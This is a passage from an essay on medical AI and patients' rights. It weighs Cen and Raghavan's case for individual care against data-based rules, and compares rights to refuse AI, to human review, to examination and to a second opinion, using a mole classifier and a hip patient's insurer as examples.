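Cen and Raghavan point out that every rule based on data fails for some people, usually without anyone knowing in advance who they are. A model may have learned from too few similar patients, be too simple to capture a pattern, have been developed in a place where patients are different, or lack an important fact. High average accuracy does not show that the rule suits a particular person, so they argue that a decision-maker should not presume it does, and should take more care to check that the person is not an exception when more harm is possible.

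The amount of care depends on how much harm the decision could do, how much relevant information about the person the rule uses (individualization), and how much uncertainty there is. More information would remove some of that uncertainty but not all of it. A doctor can find out whether a mole has bled by asking, but no examination can reveal with certainty whether a harmless mole will become cancerous in five years. An examination can reduce only the first kind of uncertainty. Where the second kind is large and the possible harm is serious, the hospital could book a later check instead.

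A hospital respects the right if it takes proper care, even if it discharges a patient who turns out to have cancer. Discharging patients by tossing a coin would violate the right of all of them, including those who were healthy.

A patient who says the score has missed something would therefore not have to show that the result was wrong, which might be impossible without the examination they are asking for. Cen and Raghavan suggest a procedure modelled on US employment discrimination cases. The patient would first show that the hospital had not properly considered harm, individual information or uncertainty. The hospital could answer that doing so would take significant resources or disproportionately harm others, and it could cite the queue as support. The patient could then suggest a solution that takes fewer resources, such as a five-minute phone call about symptoms.

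The proposal's weakness is that it sets no threshold. Any of the 3,978 people with cleared lesions could be one of the 30 with cancer. Cen and Raghavan do not say how much individual attention a 0.75% risk of cancer deserves, and they leave the measurement of harm to other work. The right also doesn't require examination by a human, so software that asked about bleeding and sent uncertain cases to a doctor might satisfy it.

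### Four rights compared

| Right | What it protects against | What it leaves unsolved | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| To refuse AI | Unwanted use of data, or of software the patient distrusts | Human mistakes, and the loss of a test that may be more accurate | A way to be assessed without the software |
| To human review | Misread images and wrong entries in the file | Facts missing from the file, and reviewers who defer to the software | Some of a specialist's time |
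| To human examination | Facts missing from the file | The examiner's own mistakes | An appointment, and more false alarms |
| To a second opinion from a human or AI | Mistakes peculiar to one doctor or model | Mistakes that both make | Possibly little for AI, more for a doctor |

The rights can also be combined. A patient could accept AI, have a second system check the result, and see a doctor only if the two disagreed. This would cost less than examining everyone, but it would not help a patient whose cancer both systems missed.

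A right to refuse AI would have been useful to the man whose mole DERM labelled benign only before the assessment, and by using it he would have exchanged the software for a dermatologist who is not clearly more accurate. A right to human review would get him a dermatologist's opinion of the same photographs. This has some value, since second readers have found a few cancers that DERM had labelled benign. A second AI system could check the photographs more cheaply, but it would also be unreliable if they were blurred or showed the wrong mole.

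An examination would let a dermatologist feel the mole, ask how it has changed and look at the rest of the patient's skin. If he has nothing new to report, his risk is low, and whether the examination is worthwhile depends on the trade-off described earlier. If he says the mole has doubled in size since the photograph, the software's result no longer describes it. His claim to an examination is then much stronger, and a right limited to patients who report such changes would cost less than one open to everybody. But it would not help someone with a melanoma they could not see.

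The woman with the broken hip has more to gain from an examination. In the earlier example, half of the patients like her needed longer than the 17 days the software predicted. If that is all anyone knows about her, an examination is worthwhile, because wrongly ending her care is plainly worse than examining her unnecessarily. There are already therapists in her building, so checking whether she can stand, reach the toilet and climb a few stairs might take less than an hour.

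Refusing AI would do little for her, because an insurer's employee could choose the same date to stop paying in order to save money. A human reviewer could notice a therapist's note that she cannot climb stairs, but not a problem nobody had written down. A second AI system might repeat the first one's error if it had learned from the same records of when insurers stopped paying in the past.

An examination would protect the patient only if the examiner were independent, the insurer kept paying for her care until the examination was over, and the insurer then acted on the findings. Independence matters because the nursing home earns money if she stays and the insurer saves money if she leaves. If payment stopped earlier, she might have to go home before being examined.
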